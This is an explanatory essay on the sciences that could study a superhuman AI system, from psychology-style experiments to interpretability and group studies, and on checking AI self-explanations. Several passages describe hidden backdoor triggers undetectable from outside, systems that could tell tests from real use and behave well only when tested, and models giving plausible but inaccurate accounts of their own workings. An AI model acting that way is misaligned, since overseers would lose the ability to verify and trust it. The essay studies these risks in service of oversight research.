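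That is a large improvement, but the questions had known answers, and the debaters could support their cases with quotations the judges knew were genuine. Someone judging a debate about immigration policy would have no such text. The models were not superhuman debaters, so the experiment gives little idea of how well people would resist a superhuman one arguing for the wrong side.

Engineers can sometimes prove that an AI system will never write to a certain file, because they can state that property exactly, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that a system is honest. The alternative is to test the system, though tests can miss a great deal. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that changes its answers and that no feasible amount of questioning from outside will reveal.

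Arthur's test worked because Merlin could not tell which network he had been shown. A test of an AI system's behaviour needs similar secrecy, because a system that could tell a test from ordinary use could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Arthur could guarantee secrecy with a coin toss, but people testing a superhuman system would have to create an artificial situation that the system could not distinguish from a real one, even though it may be much better than they are at noticing the difference.

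## Which sciences could study such a system, and what would each miss?

People could check a superhuman system's answers for years without having a science of the system itself. To build that science, they would probably start with existing ones. Researchers already study AI with methods from psychology, animal behaviour, neuroscience and sociology, and each method leads them to look at some things rather than others. If a system formed a new level of organisation, its regularities might lie where none of these methods would normally lead them to look.

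| Science | What it studies | How | What it could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine psychology | One system's answers | Experiments adapted from those on people | Regularities with no human counterpart |
| Machine behaviour | Machines in their usual surroundings | Observation, as with wild animals | Behaviour that nobody thinks to record |
| Research on model internals | Patterns of numbers inside one network | Reading the patterns and altering them | Concepts without a human word, and patterns that span many copies |
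| Social science of AI agents | Groups and their members | Staged interactions, and records of real ones | Groups whose members do not stay separate |

### Experiments designed for people

In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues propose treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. They study how a model's answers depend on its input, without looking inside the network. They want to learn how a model solves problems and predict where it will go wrong, whereas an ordinary test measures how many problems it gets right.

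Each experiment starts from a prediction that the model should answer one way if it has a certain ability and another way if it doesn't. The experimenter then has to rule out other reasons for the answer. Even a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since people who can add sometimes get easy sums wrong.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of working out what others know and think. In a story from one test, a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, not realising that the friend has just bought them. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched or beat people on several of the tests but did badly on this one. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to tell. But it did very well when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she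 knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 could draw the inference, but the original question hadn't shown this.

Asking a model about itself would be easier but may be unreliable. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a model's answers to questions about personality or morality change with the wording, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

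Findings about models also go out of date quickly. Earlier language models made many of the same reasoning mistakes as people, but later ones mostly did not. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the questions may have become too easy, or that the published experiments may have been in the models' training data. They advise experimenters to write new versions of each task and to try many wordings. A superhuman system might get perfect marks on every test designed to trip people up, which would teach psychologists very little about it.

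Hagendorff and colleagues defend the use of psychological words for machines with a distinction borrowed from ethnography. A "thin" description of a model covers only what happens inside the network. A "thick" one adds terms such as reasoning or intuition, which can help explain the model's behaviour even if no particular set of numbers corresponds to them. This defence is sensible, and it is close to the reason for recognising levels at all. But the thick terms come from the study of people and animals. A regularity with no human counterpart might look like random variation between wordings of a question, and a careful experimenter would average it out.

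### Watching machines at work

In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying machines as ethologists study animals, including where the machines normally operate. They adapted the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour: how it works, how it develops in the individual, what it is for, and how it evolved. For a program that sets prices, the answers might be the calculation it performs, the sales records it learned from, the profit it earns for its owner, and the way firms copy software that has worked for their rivals. They wanted to study single machines, groups of machines, and mixtures of machines and people.

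Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020) used this approach to study pricing software at German petrol stations without reading its code. The software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

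Researchers now also use "machine behaviour" for laboratory-style experiments on language models. *MacBehaviour* (2024), for example, presents software for running them and reports that differences in method make results hard to compare. The older observational approach remains valuable because a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Observers can record what it does in ordinary use, although a superhuman system might notice them too.

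The economists knew to look at profit margins because they already had a theory of competition. Without a theory, observers can miss something that happens constantly in front of them. People had watched bats for thousands of years before Donald Griffin and George Pierce used a new kind of microphone in 1938 to detect calls too high for humans to hear. Someone who recorded everything an AI system wrote and bought might miss a regularity in something that seemed irrelevant, such as the order in which its copies exchanged updates.

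### Reading the numbers inside

A single number inside a language model rarely has one clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than it has units. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore describes an approximate replacement for parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from 30 million "features". Many features are active only when the text involves something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers traced how these features affected one another, then checked their results by altering the features in the original model.

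When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". Their diagram suggested that the model had reached this answer partly through an intermediate step, Texas, which did not appear in its output. They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the diagram alone, because the researchers predicted the effect of their change.

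Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small part of what the model did. They call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts. The model they studied dates from 2024, and a superhuman one would presumably be harder to explain.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues started from a different question, which is what a model is ready to say. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its state, to the next. For a middle layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its state would affect the final state, both at that word and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

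J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(middle state)

If we multiply a middle state by J and then apply the model's usual step for turning final states into words, we get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is ready to mention, even if it never does. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention spiders from what the model is about to write in one sentence.

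When the model was given the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it had a high score for "spider", a word that appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

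These word-like patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, but the model seems to depend on them for deliberate reasoning. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

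Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of the human brain, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but note that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and that it largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in a brain.

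The method's main limitation is its vocabulary. It has one pattern for each token, which is a word or part of a word, so a concept without a one-token name appears in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection", a way of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to realise that they belong together. A concept that nobody has named might appear as several unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues find some readings that they cannot interpret. These could be noise, faults in the method or real content, so researchers could look for new concepts among them, but the readings are not evidence that such concepts exist.

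These tools also examine one network as it processes one piece of text. If the new regularities were in how thousands of copies merged and divided, the tools would miss them, just as a neuroscientist with a perfect record of one shopper's brain would not see inflation.

### Studying the population

Social scientists are used to finding regularities without following every individual. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of economists, who can imperfectly predict recessions from unemployment, interest rates and share prices. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that researchers have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and rules for handling conflict affect what groups achieve, but that hardly anyone has applied this work to AI reasoning.

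Psychologists who study groups sometimes plant an actor among the participants. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, did the same on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Their agents looked like ordinary users but posted tasks with known answers, then left the others to respond. The researchers counted the population as collectively intelligent only if

result of the group > best result of any member working alone

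The population failed largely because most posts got no replies. Agents that did reply were often able to combine the information correctly. Nobody could have discovered this problem by testing the agents one at a time.

However, the criterion is too demanding as a test for a new level, because a group can have regularities of its own without achieving anything. For example, engineers can predict how a traffic jam will move backwards along a road, even though the jam doesn't help any of the drivers.

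An experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) comes closer to what we would need. They repeatedly paired up agents in groups of 24 to 200 and asked both agents in each pair to choose a name from a list, rewarding them if they chose the same one. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name. Some groups also favoured particular names even though agents tested alone had shown no preference. An experimenter who studied only individual first choices would miss this group preference, though it presumably follows from how agents respond to success and failure.

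These methods need stable members, so they would not suit copies that constantly merged. A social scientist could still count each copy's messages, but the counts might mean little because no copy would stay separate for long.

The investigator's position also matters. Evans and colleagues mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. People who worked alongside millions of AI agents might be in the same position. But later historians have understood such systems far better than the scribes did, partly because they could compare the records of many scribes and cities. To understand a new system from the inside, people would need something similar, such as access to several systems or to the records of the whole one.

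### When the concepts come from machines

Researchers in all four fields begin with human concepts. If those were not enough, people could ask an AI system to find better ones. The result might be a science whose basic ideas no person had thought of.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called the resulting difficulty the anthropocentric predicament in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). The predicament is how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. He distinguished fully automated science, which could use whatever concepts worked best for machines, from the mixed kind we have now, in which someone has to put the results into a form that people can use. Meteorologists do this when they turn simulation output into a map. The predicament arises in the mixed kind, and any human science of a superhuman system would be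 mixed too.

People have faced a milder version of this problem with instruments. In 1611 Galileo's guests in Rome used his telescope to read an inscription on a distant building, which anyone could walk over and check. This gave them some reason to trust what the telescope showed in the sky, where nobody could go. We could likewise test a machine's concepts on problems we can solve by other means. But success on those problems is weaker evidence about harder ones, especially if the machine handles the two in different ways.

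Ted Chiang imagined the extreme case in a short story, *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000. It takes the form of a scientific journal article written 25 years after a human last submitted original research. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their discoveries directly from mind to mind, while other people get only simplified accounts in ordinary language. Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting metahuman work. Some study the simplified accounts, some take apart metahuman devices to find out how they work, and others try to infer from a distance what metahumans are doing in their laboratories.

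Chiang's story describes a coherent possibility, in which science continues and humans understand some of it without contributing to it. The story isn't evidence of what would happen, and its superior minds, the metahumans, are altered people rather than machines. As long as engineers controlled an AI system, researchers could experiment on it, an advantage Chiang's scientists don't have with the metahumans.

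### What would be left for human scientists?

People could still choose the questions. When AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, they were answering a question mathematicians had asked. A superhuman system might suggest better questions, but people would have their own reasons for preferring some answers to others. A patient who can't follow the biochemistry of two treatments can still decide whether she would rather live longer or feel less ill. Similarly, people could judge which of a system's discoveries mattered to them, if someone could explain the consequences. They would be poor judges of a discovery that mattered only for further theory they could not follow.

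Researchers could also run tests, for example by asking the system to forecast what its copies will do over the next week, sealing the forecast, and comparing it with what happens. They would have to make sure that the system could not make its own forecast come true.

Researchers would probably spend most of their time on translation, using the kind of step-by-step comparison that physics teachers use to explain the atom. People may also be most likely to need the system's help with this task.

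### When the translator is the thing being studied

If people ask a system to explain itself, they rely on it for their evidence, and it could give them a consistent account that is mistaken or dishonest.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the total at about 92. Another computed that the total ended in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave the right answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This was not necessarily a lie, because the model had learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations and to do arithmetic through a separate process.

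One reply is that we can judge an explanation by its predictions, whoever gave it. If a system predicts that changing one quantity inside it will change another, engineers can make the change and check the result.

Researchers can also compare the explanation with what happens inside the network, which is how they caught the discrepancy over 36 and 59. This check is less independent if they use a language model to describe what they find. Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text descriptions may include details that the network's activity doesn't support. Their own method avoids that problem by calculating word scores directly from the network, but they caution that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the patterns it detects.

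Other people and other AI systems can provide a further check. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the core claims of Gurnee and colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He works for a competitor of Anthropic, so this is better evidence than a second experiment by the same team. Several AI systems could also translate the same theory separately, and people could compare the versions. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from much the same text.

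A system's reports about itself have some value. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, it named the right one in most trials. The model also tracked the length of each line of text and broke lines in the right places, but a number appeared in the word-like patterns only when the task required the model to report the length or reason about it. So a system's account of itself may be fairly reliable for deliberate reasoning but poor for everything it does automatically.

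Most English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few can state the rule. Linguists find such rules by asking speakers which sentences sound right and working out the pattern themselves. Researchers could study a superhuman system the same way, by asking it for thousands of small judgements instead of one overall explanation.

None of these checks would show that a translation was complete. Every entry in a phrase book can be correct while half the language is missing, and a new level's most important concepts might be exactly the ones that had no translation. People could at least measure the loss. Suppose that guessing predicts a system's choices 50% of the time, the machine's own theory predicts them 90% of the time, and people using the translated theory manage 70%. The translation has then preserved half of the theory's advantage over guessing:

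(70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = ½

The missing half might be due to calculation, since people are slow and make mistakes. To find out, they could program an ordinary computer to apply the translated theory. If its forecasts were right 90% of the time, people would have had the whole theory and lacked only the speed and accuracy to use it. If its forecasts were still right only 70% of the time, part of the theory would have been lost in translation.
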